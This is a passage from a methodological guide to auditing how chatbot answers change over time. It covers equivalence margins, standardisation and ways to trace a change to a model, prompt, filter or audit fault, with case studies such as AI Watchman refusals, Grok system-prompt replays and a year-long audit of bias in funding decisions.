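To show stability, the auditor needs an *equivalence test*. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest change that would not matter, and then looks for evidence that the true change is smaller. If the whole 90 percent interval for the change lies within the margin, the auditor can claim equivalence at the 5 percent level. With a margin of 5 points, the small audit above fails. The audit with 60 questions a day for 25 days has a standard error of 2.3 points and would pass, because its interval for the same one-point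 rise runs from −2.7 to +4.7. If answers are independent and the share is near 50 percent, the auditor needs about 1,700 answers per wave to have an 80 percent chance of showing that an unchanged system is within 5 points.

Richter and colleagues let the auditor ignore changes below a chosen size, but their test starts by assuming that the change is within this tolerance. If the test raises no alarm, the model may be stable or the sample may be too small. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses a similar problem in searches for failures by testing two opposite assumptions, that the system has no failure modes and that the auditor will find one. The system can therefore pass or fail the audit, or the result can be inconclusive.

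The margin depends on a judgement about what matters, and the auditor should set it before seeing the results. Nicholson describes a proposal from finance to allow generated figures to vary by up to 5 percent. Richter and colleagues suggest comparing against a harmless change, and in one experiment they set the margin at the difference that new sampling settings made to the same model's outputs. For the rent answers, the difference between two competing chatbots could be a useful guide, since tenants already accept that much variation when they choose one.

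By that standard, most of the judgements in Vasilyev's study were stable. Leaving aside Mistral, a chatbot's scores for presidential actions differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points after 25 days, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points between chatbots from different companies on the same day. On average, 94 percent of all scores for an action were within one point of its median. Two configurations gave opposite signs to the same action in only 4.3 percent of comparisons. All five ranked the four administrations in the same order over the month as a whole, even with the three service changes. Vasilyev did not run a formal equivalence test, but these figures show how large the differences were, which is more informative than a failure to find any. They cover only one month and one wording of each prompt, and agreement among chatbots does not show that their scores are correct.

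## Finding the cause of a change

Suppose the tests confirm that the share of answers about rent that give too little building as the main cause has fallen from 65 to 41 percent. The auditor still doesn't know why. The change has six main possible explanations, and each predicts something that can help distinguish it from the others.

| Candidate cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| A new model | The old and new versions answer differently on the same day, with the same instructions |
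| Changed instructions or filters | The app's answers change while the API's do not, or the old instructions bring back the old answers |
| Changed search results | The change disappears when the auditor turns search off or supplies the pages found in March |
| Events in the world | Rival chatbots change in the same way, and answers about the past stay the same |
| A changed mix of users or questions | The change disappears when each type of question has the same weight in both waves |
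| A fault in the audit | Saved March answers get new scores, or rival systems and unrelated questions all change on the same day |

The auditor can usually check the last two causes in the table with data already on file, so it makes sense to start with them. The time-insensitive and baseline questions in the panel help with several of the others. Small details of the service can also help, such as the renamed incognito mode that accompanied Mistral's change in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*.

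A change can also have several causes. A new model often comes with a new system prompt, and the model may have learned about the summer's events in training. News can also lead a company to change its filters, and then both the news and the filter change are causes.

### A changed mix of questions or users

A chatbot's overall rate of hedging can change even if its rate for each type of question stays the same. Suppose the auditor works from conversations that tenants donate each month. The chatbot hedges in 10 percent of its answers about the law, such as how much notice a landlord must give, and in 40 percent of its answers about the future, such as whether rents will fall. In March, 70 percent of the questions are about the law and 30 percent are about the future, so the overall rate is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 percent. By September, worried tenants are asking for more forecasts and the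 questions are split evenly, so the overall rate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 percent.

The remedy is *standardisation*, which means using the same weights in every wave. If $w_k$ is the fixed weight of question type $k$ and $r_k$ is the hedging rate for that type, the standardised rate is

$$\sum_k w_k r_k.$$

With March's 70/30 weights, the rate is 19 percent in both months and the false rise disappears.

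Often the mix and the behaviour both change. If September's rates were 12 and 44 percent, the overall rate would be 28 percent, nine points higher than in March. With March's weights, the same rates would give 21.6 percent, so behaviour accounts for 2.6 of the nine points and the mix for the other 6.4. Using September's weights for both months would put the effect of behaviour at 3 points, so the auditor should choose the weights in advance. The overall rate can also rise when both individual rates fall. If hedging fell to 8 and 38 percent, the new mix would still raise the overall rate from 19 to 23 percent.

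Standardisation can adjust only for differences the auditor has recorded. In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, for example, it could not have corrected for a change in the kind of people who rated conversations on a given subject. A fixed question panel avoids most of this problem, as long as every question gets an answer in every wave.

### The refusals that AI Watchman recorded

AI Watchman, a monitoring system that Dai and colleagues described in October 2025, tests models on a fixed set of Wikipedia pages. The researchers matched 421 social issues in 52 categories to 3,121 pages and froze the version of each page. Every two weeks, the system sends the pages to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek with the instruction "repeat after me", using both English and Chinese for DeepSeek. It also sends the pages weekly to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter for harmful text. The system counts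 a reply as a refusal if it contains an error code or a phrase from a predefined list.

Refusal rates were low, as one would expect for encyclopedia articles, ranging from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. But they varied greatly by subject, and DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of pages on sensitive Chinese topics.

Some runs were incomplete, which created a mix effect. DeepSeek's measured refusal rate in English rose from 2.54 percent on 14 August 2025 to 4.66 percent on 29 August, but the number of refusals fell from 96 to 69. The second run covered only 1,480 of the usual 3,774 items (some pages are counted more than once because they appear under several topics). Over the whole study, there were only seven English pages that DeepSeek refused in some runs but not in others, so nearly all of the increase in the rate must come from which pages the run included. Comparing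 only the pages present in both runs would remove the mix effect.

Complaints about length account for almost the whole difference between the refusal rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8 percent of its refusals, and GPT-5 did so in 5.2 percent. Without these refusals, the rates would be about 1.2 and 1.1 percent. GPT-5 also withholds text in ways that AI Watchman does not count, such as offering a neutral summary, leaving out the graphic parts, or stopping halfway to ask whether to continue. Both findings are reasons for caution about treating the difference as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less, as Dai and colleagues do.

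AI Watchman's lists of refusal phrases can also become outdated. Dai and colleagues built a list for each model by reading its first full set of replies, and they had to write an almost entirely new one for GPT-5. They later developed classifiers for subtler forms of refusal, but left them out of the regular monitoring because checking the results by hand took too long.

OpenAI had not announced the two changes that attracted the most attention. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages related to Israel rose from 20 to 60 percent. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent about a week later.

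The pages were the same each time, and a plain API request includes no search results, so the news could not have reached the models directly. The moderation endpoint flagged 89 or 90 items in every full run that summer, which suggests that neither the pages nor the program that sent them had changed. The remaining explanations are a change in the models or their filters, and chance.

Chance is a serious possibility because each topic has about ten pages at most, and AI Watchman requests each page only once per run. The rise in GPT-5's abortion refusals came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The Israel comparison is also less reliable because GPT-4.1's 18 August run covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 items and may have missed some relevant pages.

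Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by sending four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Never refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Never refused | 0 |

The repeats show that the September refusals were not a fluke, but there were no August repeats to compare them with. The third page gives some indirect evidence of an increase. If GPT-4.1 had always refused it 75 percent of the time, the chance of even two earlier runs without a refusal would have been only 6 percent. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase, and that seems right. The increase on Israel is plausible but less certain, since they report no such check for it.

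Repeating everything would be expensive, at about $55 per run for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. But an auditor could choose a few sensitive subjects in advance and repeat only those. Sending ten pages to GPT-4.1 twenty times would add roughly $3.50 to each run.

The evidence for the suggested causes is much weaker than the evidence of change. Dai and colleagues point out that ceasefire talks over Gaza were in the news in August, and that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication on 3 September. Only the timing supports either link, and it is approximate because a full round of queries takes about ten days. With 52 categories tracked, some increase will usually fall close to some news story, especially on subjects that are nearly always in the news.

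Comparing models leaves the cause of the change uncertain. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint did not refuse more pages about Israel, which counts against a company-wide policy, although OpenAI could have been trying out a policy on one model. GPT-5's refusals on abortion mentioned dosages and medical procedures, so a general tightening of medical advice would explain them as well as a response to Texas would. Testing pages about other medicines would help separate these two explanations. Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about the reason, and Metaxa and Engler write that such data "cannot prove a definitive causal link".

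### Replaying old instructions

If a company publishes its system prompts, an outsider can test their effect directly as well as compare dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used on an earlier date. Because the questions stayed the same, differences between the answers came from the prompts or from random variation.

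One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May 2025 prompt, Grok avoided answering. With the 6 July prompt, which included an instruction to be "politically incorrect", it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. The prompts in use by 11 July moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) also quotes the finding that about a third of the answers moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

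Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that users were complaining of a similar shift to the right after new instructions told Grok to assume that some media information was biased. The experiment is good evidence that the instructions can cause such a shift. It can't show that they caused everything users saw, because xAI may have changed the model or its filters in the same weeks.

The dates of system prompt edits matter more when edits are frequent. As examples of how fast companies respond to unwanted behaviour, *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, reproduces several changes that xAI made to its "Ask Grok" prompt within one week. An auditor who collected outputs monthly would have to rerun the audit on each version to match a shift to one of these changes. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reports that a statistical audit for ideological bias also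 works on prompts as long as these. The paper compared Grok 4's published prompt with a copy altered to favour a conservative Christian worldview.

When a company keeps its prompts secret, the auditor can compare the app with the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* did this by asking chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups and migration. In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. A few days later, they had settled at 70 to 75. Ratings through the API averaged 24.8 both times.

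Two control statements, one that scientists accept and one that they reject, got the expected scores throughout, so Grok had not started rating every statement higher. The cause was therefore probably in the app rather than in the model that the API provides. Elon Musk had shared a post on 7 November about an update to Grok's system prompts, which fits this explanation, but xAI documented no change.

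The comparison can't show which part of the app was responsible. It could have been the system prompt, a filter, or routing to another model. A filter is plausible because *Dual Standards* (2026) found that the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini moderated sensitive statements more strictly than their APIs.

### When a change coincides with a release

*Changing Tunes*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tracked three companies' models for 36 weeks using 200 political questions on 12 topics. The models' answers drifted slightly to the right, and the drift often coincided with a model release, which makes releases the obvious candidate for the cause. The drift was larger on some topics and in some models than in others. The models generally stayed neutral, though they hedged more over time.

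A single shift that coincides with a release is weak evidence that the release caused it. Suppose a company makes six well-spaced releases in 36 weeks, and a shift counts as coinciding if it occurs in the week of a release or the week after. That covers 12 of the 36 weeks, so a shift at a random time has a one-in-three chance of coinciding. The chance that four separate shifts at random times would all coincide is about 1 percent, so four coinciding shifts are good evidence that releases contribute to them.

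Even then, the auditor doesn't know what in the release caused the shift. It could be the model's training, a new system prompt, different filters or more recent information. Recent information is a particular concern here because the questions came from real changes in regulation. If a government relaxes a rule in spring, a model with that information may describe the law in terms that score further to the right. The auditor also can't tell from the timing alone whether the company wanted the shift.

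The best test is to keep asking the old version the same questions for a while after the new one comes out. Suppose the average slant on rent control is as follows.

| Version | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| New | Not yet released | +0.30 |

If both versions had the same instructions and settings, the 0.18-point difference between them in September comes from the new model. Everything else that happened between March and September changed the old version's result by only 0.02 points. The auditor has to run this test promptly because companies withdraw old models, as xAI did with Grok 3 after Timoneda tested it.

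Old versions of open-weight models remain available. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations from each of four model families: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They gave each model five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 items per test and three styles of prompt, for 180 evaluations in all. They ran fixed copies of the models themselves, so no company could change the instructions, filters or search results during the study.

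Scores changed by 8.0 percentage points on average from one generation to the next, ignoring direction, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse. In a simulation that treated the results as independent, chance alone produced an average change of about 2.2 points. The average was still 7.7 points when the number of parameters stayed the same, so size was not the main reason for the changes.

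This is strong evidence that a new release can change behaviour on its own. But each generation differed in several ways, including its training data and fine-tuning, and Fan and colleagues do not try to separate their effects. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in commercial chatbots.

A fault in the audit could also have contributed. The truthfulness score fell from 51.3 percent for Qwen 2 to 24.7 percent for Qwen 2.5. The tests cut replies off after 64 tokens. One of the three prompt styles asked for some reasoning, and for that style the program scored the last answer letter in the reply. If Qwen 2.5 wrote longer reasoning, the program may sometimes have scored a letter from the middle of it. An auditor who sees a fall this large should read a sample of the replies before attributing the fall to the model.

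### Tracing a change to a stage of training

To find out which part of training changes a model's views, researchers have to train models themselves. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts*, training four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families in two stages. The models first learned to imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*), then learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better (*preference optimisation*).

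During training, the researchers repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the issue, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92 percent.

The choice of examples had a large effect. After fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points, mostly within the first tenth of training. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, neutrality hardly changed, but support for immigration rose by 15 points. These results match the datasets, neither of which was meant to teach political views. Of the relevant examples, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent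 in Alpaca were supportive.

Preference optimisation deserves more suspicion as a cause of change than Bhatia and colleagues suggest. They conclude that preference optimisation with two popular datasets changed the models' stances very little. On abortion, the three methods raised the probability of a supportive answer by only 5 to 11 points, but on climate change, one method raised it by 27 points and another by 20. An auditor of a commercial chatbot would consider 27 points a major drift.

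They also found that the effect was probably limited by the standard datasets, in which the better and worse answers usually differed in style and seldom in stance. When Bhatia and colleagues made pairs that took opposite sides and marked the supportive answer as better, training with DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. Training on the same data with PPO, which penalises movement away from the starting model, had no effect, so the size of a shift can depend heavily on the training method.

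A developer can run this kind of test on its real products. For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers took the versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from before fine-tuning, applied only the supervised stage, and compared the results with the released models. Scores on safety tests were very similar, so the later stages seem to have had little effect on the properties tested. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other companies' models, and they did not test for political slant.

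OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a smaller oddity to one reward. After launching GPT-5.1, the company noticed that its models had begun mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent, and that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 66.7 percent of those mentions but only 2.5 percent of all responses. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures when training that personality, and that the habit had spread beyond it.

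Those shares imply that a "Nerdy" response was about 78 times as likely to contribute a mention as any other response. If the setting's share of responses had doubled to 5 percent, mentions would have risen by about two-thirds without any change in the model. An outsider could have told these explanations apart by asking the same questions with each personality, but could not have found the faulty reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

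### Who can establish what

The strength of a causal claim depends mainly on what the auditor can change while keeping everything else the same.

| Position, from weakest to strongest | What the auditor can do | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with dates only | Match the change to releases or news | A possible cause |
| Outsider with comparisons | Replay old prompts, or compare versions, app and API | Which part of the service probably changed |
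| Holder of the model's weights | Run both versions under identical conditions, examine their internals, train copies | That the model itself changed, and what kinds of training could have changed it |
| Developer | Rerun a stage of the real training with one element removed | Which data, reward or instruction caused the change |

Someone who has the weights of a model's old and new versions can sometimes find out what it learned in between. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's internal activity on the first few tokens of random text before and after training on a narrow subject. Adding the difference to the model's activity makes it produce text that resembles the training material. This method might reveal that a model had been trained further on landlords' press releases. The traces would probably be harder to read in a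 normal new version, because its training covers many subjects.

Developers have the best access, but they don't always use it to run a full experiment. In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI reports what it believes caused the change, and outsiders can't check this. A company also has an interest in describing a deliberate change as an accident, or in not describing it at all. Its internal records could settle whether a change was deliberate, which no comparison of outputs can do.

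Suppose the old version still cites too little building in 64 percent of its September answers about rent, and the new version does so in 41 percent. Both ran through the API with the same instructions and no search. The auditor can then state that the new model caused most of the change in the API's answers. To extend the claim to what tenants read, the auditor needs to find the same shift in the app. The auditor would have to ask the company whether it retrained the model to be more favorable to planners or didn't know that the answers had changed.

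## How long a result holds and when to repeat the audit

An audit describes the answers an auditor collected from one model identifier on particular dates. If a housing charity quotes September's figure of 41 percent the following May, the company may have replaced the model by then, and the charity could not tell this from the published result.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, uses *temporal validity* to mean the period in which a result still describes what the identifier returns. Facchini repeated one audit over 13 months to find out how long that period lasts.

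### The same audit a year later

The audit asked language models to act as a venture capitalist who reads a short pitch for a language-learning tool, decides whether to invest, and names an amount in euros. Founders differed only in name, matching pronouns and university. Each of the 36 names signalled a gender and one of six origins. Three universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua), and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing every name with every university gave 216 founders, and each model judged every founder 25 times, for 5,400 answers per run.

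Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, a third round tested six models on the original pitch and five new ones. The three rounds took 248,400 calls.

By September 2026, GPT-4.1, requested as a locked snapshot, was the only one of the four original models still available under its old name through the same service. The prompts were identical in both years, character for character. The table gives the nine measured effects in standard deviations of the amount offered. For example, founders from elite universities were offered €16,950 more on average in 2025, or 0.47 standard deviations.

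| Effect on GPT-4.1's offer | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latin American name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
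| University in Britain | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Eight of the nine effects shrank over the year, and the set as a whole changed significantly (joint test, p = 0.005). None of them changed detectably in the following five weeks.

The evidence about any single effect is weaker. With the founder name as the unit of analysis, Facchini found no single change that remained significant after correction for nine tests. But the audit was unlikely to detect the fall in the elite premium, which was only 0.10. With 36 names, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.18 before correction.

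The joint result also deserves some caution. The audit used 36 names, below the common threshold of about 50 groups for formulas of this kind. The five effects for origin are all measured against the same six White American names, so higher offers to those six founders alone would have lowered all five. GPT-4.1's answers probably changed, but the audit can't establish why. OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model or served a different model under the same name.

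### The same bias in a different form

The premium for elite education ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations across all 16 runs on the original pitch, which used ten models from five companies. The companies' newer models had it too, but its size depended on the measurement method.

| Company | Premium, old model | Premium, new model | Gap in euros, old | Gap in euros, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
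| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

Mistral's premium more than doubled when measured in standard deviations, even though the gap in euros narrowed, because the new model's offers varied much less. OpenAI's premium showed the opposite pattern. Auditors who compare models should therefore publish both the raw and standardised gaps.

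In DeepSeek's new model, the bias toward founders from elite universities shifted from how much money they got to whether they got any. The old model was 7 percentage points more likely to fund these founders than others, and the new one was 33 points more likely. Among founders who got money, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An audit that tracked only those amounts would have reported a large improvement.

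Joint tests found different effects in all four pairs of old and new models. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction across all the pairs. OpenAI's old and new models were the only pair that Facchini tested on the same day. In the other three pairs, the new model's effect can't be separated from a year of other changes.

### Auditing a class of models

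Facchini explains these results with a theory of *evidence anchoring*. The theory distinguishes cases by whether a property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and by whether the organisation responsible for the system also controls when the model changes. If a bias belongs to the class but the evidence is about one model that another company controls, the evidence can go out of date even though the bias persists.

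One remedy is to test current models from several companies in every wave and report the direction and range of the effect. In this case, the finding that these companies' models favour founders from elite universities held for 13 months, but the estimate of 0.47 for GPT-4.1's premium did not. A fund that switches to a new model should expect the premium until it has evidence to the contrary, but it must run its own test to measure the size.

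The third round supports the claim about direction. The premium was significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of the other five models, the largest premium across the six pitches was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. GPT-4.1's premium was 1.3 times as large in 2025 as in 2026, so its size depended more on the pitch than on the year.

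The theory has less support. Facchini developed it, and three of the four hypotheses, after collecting the September 2025 and September 2026 data, and presents the comparison as a consistency check. The only prediction made before its data were collected was the direction of the result in the six-pitch test. Facchini also chose the elite premium partly because it was large and present across models, so it was likely to persist. Other properties may not belong to a class. GPT-4.1's premium for French names disappeared within a year, and in Timoneda's audit Grok stopped accommodating liberals from one release to the next.

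Each model had only one repeat run after five weeks, so nobody knows how much runs normally differ. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in that time, more than GPT-4.1's changed in a year, but the rise could be lasting or ordinary variation. The audit covers a single task, and Facchini did not check whether people associate the names with the intended origins. The audit also does not show that the premium is unfair, since a degree may carry some information about a founder.

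### How much warning companies give

An auditor could plan around changes if companies announced them early enough. Facchini read the public documents of the five companies and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models, and compared the notice they promised with what happened to the models in the study.

| Company | Minimum notice for generally available models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
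| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for the GPT-4.1 snapshot |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement among the models tested |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service used on 14 May 2026 |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or legal reasons, but the company did not cite either. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model or a notice period for a particular model. Companies make those promises in documentation, which they can edit. Facchini coded the 43 passages alone, with a language model's help. Large customers may have better terms.

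These periods apply to retirements, and smaller changes may come without notice. According to OpenAI's documents, its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a changelog, but the answers did not indicate it.

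### When to run a new wave

Because companies decide when their models change, Facchini recommends repeating an audit after a model changes instead of at a fixed interval. For the rent audit, the auditor could write the following list before the first wave.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The company announces a new model or a retirement | Put the full panel to the old and new models on the same days |
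| The name or configuration code returned with the answers changes | Run a full wave through the API |
| The app gets a new system prompt, filter or memory feature | Run a full wave in the app, with an API sample for comparison |
| A daily check raises an alarm | Run a full wave in the place where the alarm occurred |
| The city adopts rent control, or an election begins | Run a full wave on several chatbots |
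| The judge model changes | Rescore the saved answers |

A retirement sets a deadline for comparing the old and new models. For the GPT-4.1 snapshot, it is 14 January 2027.

The list also needs a minimum schedule, because companies don't announce every change. Suppose changes that matter occur at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance that a result still holds after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. With three such changes a year, that chance is 78 percent after one month, 47 percent after three months and 5 percent after a year. Three is only an assumed rate, which an auditor should replace with an estimate from earlier waves.

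A full wave every three months is a reasonable minimum for a locked snapshot. That is too slow for an identifier like OpenAI's "chat-latest", because OpenAI replaced the model behind it every six to nine weeks between June and November 2026. A monthly wave would suit it better.

Between waves, the auditor can ask the 60 housing questions once a day and plot the results on a control chart. If the daily share has a standard deviation of 8 points, the chart described earlier would take about a week to detect a 10-point shift. It would raise a false alarm about once in 15 months, provided the auditor knows the starting level well. At half a cent per request, a year of daily checks costs about $110.

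### What to record and keep

Some of the information an auditor needs later is available only at the time of the request.

| Record for every answer | Use |
|---|---|
| Date, time and time zone | Match a change to a release or an event |
| Identifier requested, identifier returned and any configuration code | Detect a redirect |
| Settings, system prompt, pages found by search, state of the account's memory | Repeat the request under the same conditions |
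| Exact prompt and its hash, a short code that changes if any character does | Prove that the question stayed the same |
| Complete reply, including refusals and errors | Rescore it, and check that failures are not lopsided |
| Versions of the codebook and judge, with the judge's raw reply | Separate a change in scoring from a change in answers |

Facchini's 2025 records lack the identifier that came back with each answer, because the program did not store it. Billing records later confirmed the use of three of the models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to confirm the use of GPT-4.1. Auditors should therefore download their bills after every wave. Even with complete records, they can't rely on the returned name to detect every change, since Claude Fable 5.1's answers changed in October under the same name.

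Failed replies belong in the archive because they may not occur at random. In the third round, 162 of Claude's replies did not follow the required format, and this happened more often with founders from minority groups (0.73 percent) than with others (0.27 percent). Facchini recovered a decision from all 162. Leaving them out would have slightly biased the estimates for Claude.

An archive should also be hard to alter. The auditor can publish a hash of each wave's files on the day collection ends and release the files later. Anyone can then check that the auditor did not edit March's answers after seeing September's.

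### Deciding in advance what a change will lead to

If the auditor decides which changes matter after seeing the results, a company or a campaigner can argue that the auditor chose the threshold to fit those results. The auditor can avoid this by publishing a rule beforehand, based on an equivalence margin (see "Telling a real change from random variation"), here 5 points.

| 90 percent interval for the change | Conclusion | Action |
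|---|---|---|
| Entirely within 5 points of zero | No change that matters | Keep to the schedule |
| Crosses the 5-point mark | Unclear | Repeat the wave once within a month and publish either way |
| Entirely beyond 5 points | A change that matters | Look for the cause, send the company the data and publish |

With a standard error of 2.3 points, the interval extends 3.8 points on each side of the estimate. An estimate below 1.2 points therefore counts as no meaningful change, one above 8.8 counts as a meaningful change, and anything in between is unclear. Repeating the September wave only reduces the standard error to about 2.0, because the auditor can't collect more answers from March. Collecting twice as many answers in the first wave as in later ones is therefore worthwhile.

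The rule should cover at least one measure besides the main one, because bias can move from one measure to another. DeepSeek's bias moved from the amount to the funding decision. Similarly, a chatbot could stop naming landlords as the main cause of high rents but recommend rent caps more often.

### What the published report must contain

The sentence that states the main finding should also state its limits, so that a newspaper quoting only that sentence includes them. For the rent audit, it might read as follows, with the exact identifier replacing the bracketed words.

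> [model identifier] named too little building as the main cause of high rents in 41 percent of 1,500 answers to 60 questions (95 percent interval 38 to 44). The answers were collected through the API, without web search, from 1 to 25 September 2026. In March the figure was 65 percent. This result expires when the company changes the model or on 25 December 2026, whichever comes first.

The rest of the report must include enough for a sceptical reader to check that sentence. It needs the codebook, the public part of the question panel and the procedure that produced the hidden part. It also needs the number of failed requests, the noise floor, the judge's agreement with human readers on each variable, and every variable tested, including those that did not change. The report should give the plan's date, list any departures from the plan, and say who paid for the audit and whether the company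 knew about it in advance.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI tools they use in hiring. According to Facchini, the result serves as evidence for up to a year. None of the notice periods in the documents is that long. If a hiring tool ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash when it was audited in September 2025, that audit would still have been less than a year old in June 2026, after Google had shut the model down.

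Article 72 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) comes closer to a longitudinal audit because it requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. But the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union amended the act in July 2026, and these rules now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists employment among the uses covered in 2027. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

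Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether older systems are covered will depend largely on whether a new model behind an old identifier counts as a significant change. The act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment adds fines for breaching this duty. A notice period would fit naturally in such an agreement, though by Facchini's reading the act does not set one. A general chatbot that explains high rents would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

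American federal rules deal directly with political slant only in AI that the government buys. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directs agencies to require truthfulness and ideological neutrality in new contracts for language models. Vendors must supply documentation and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts, and can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions in May for putting these terms into its own contracts.

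The memo sets no interval for retesting a purchased model. A footnote suggests that agencies consider asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds features. The reporting system depends on users noticing individual bad answers, so it would probably miss a shift from 50 to 60 percent in the share of answers that use a particular framing. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.

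The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has added a contract clause on AI. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes it as a step ahead of formal rulemaking, and Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gives its starting date as 19 October 2026. An early draft would have made contractors notify the government of certain changes to their AI systems, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. Anyone who audits a system bought through GSA should check whether the contract includes this duty, because a notice could trigger a repeat of the audit.

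### The case for standing public monitoring

None of these rules would produce a record of what chatbots told the public about rents or elections. Metaxa and Engler argue for permanent monitoring systems that question many models daily or weekly on a wide range of topics and keep the answers. Without such a record, researchers could not find out later whether a chatbot's answers about voting had affected turnout.

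Monitoring would also help researchers who do not suspect bias. Metaxa and Engler do not regard persuasive chatbots as good or bad in themselves. They cite an experiment in which people learned as much about political issues from a chatbot as from Google Search. A shared archive would let researchers compare companies and test whether a change in answers preceded a change in opinion. Metaxa and Engler expect chatbots to become part of search, fact-checking and content moderation, so their answers could reach people who never open a chat app.

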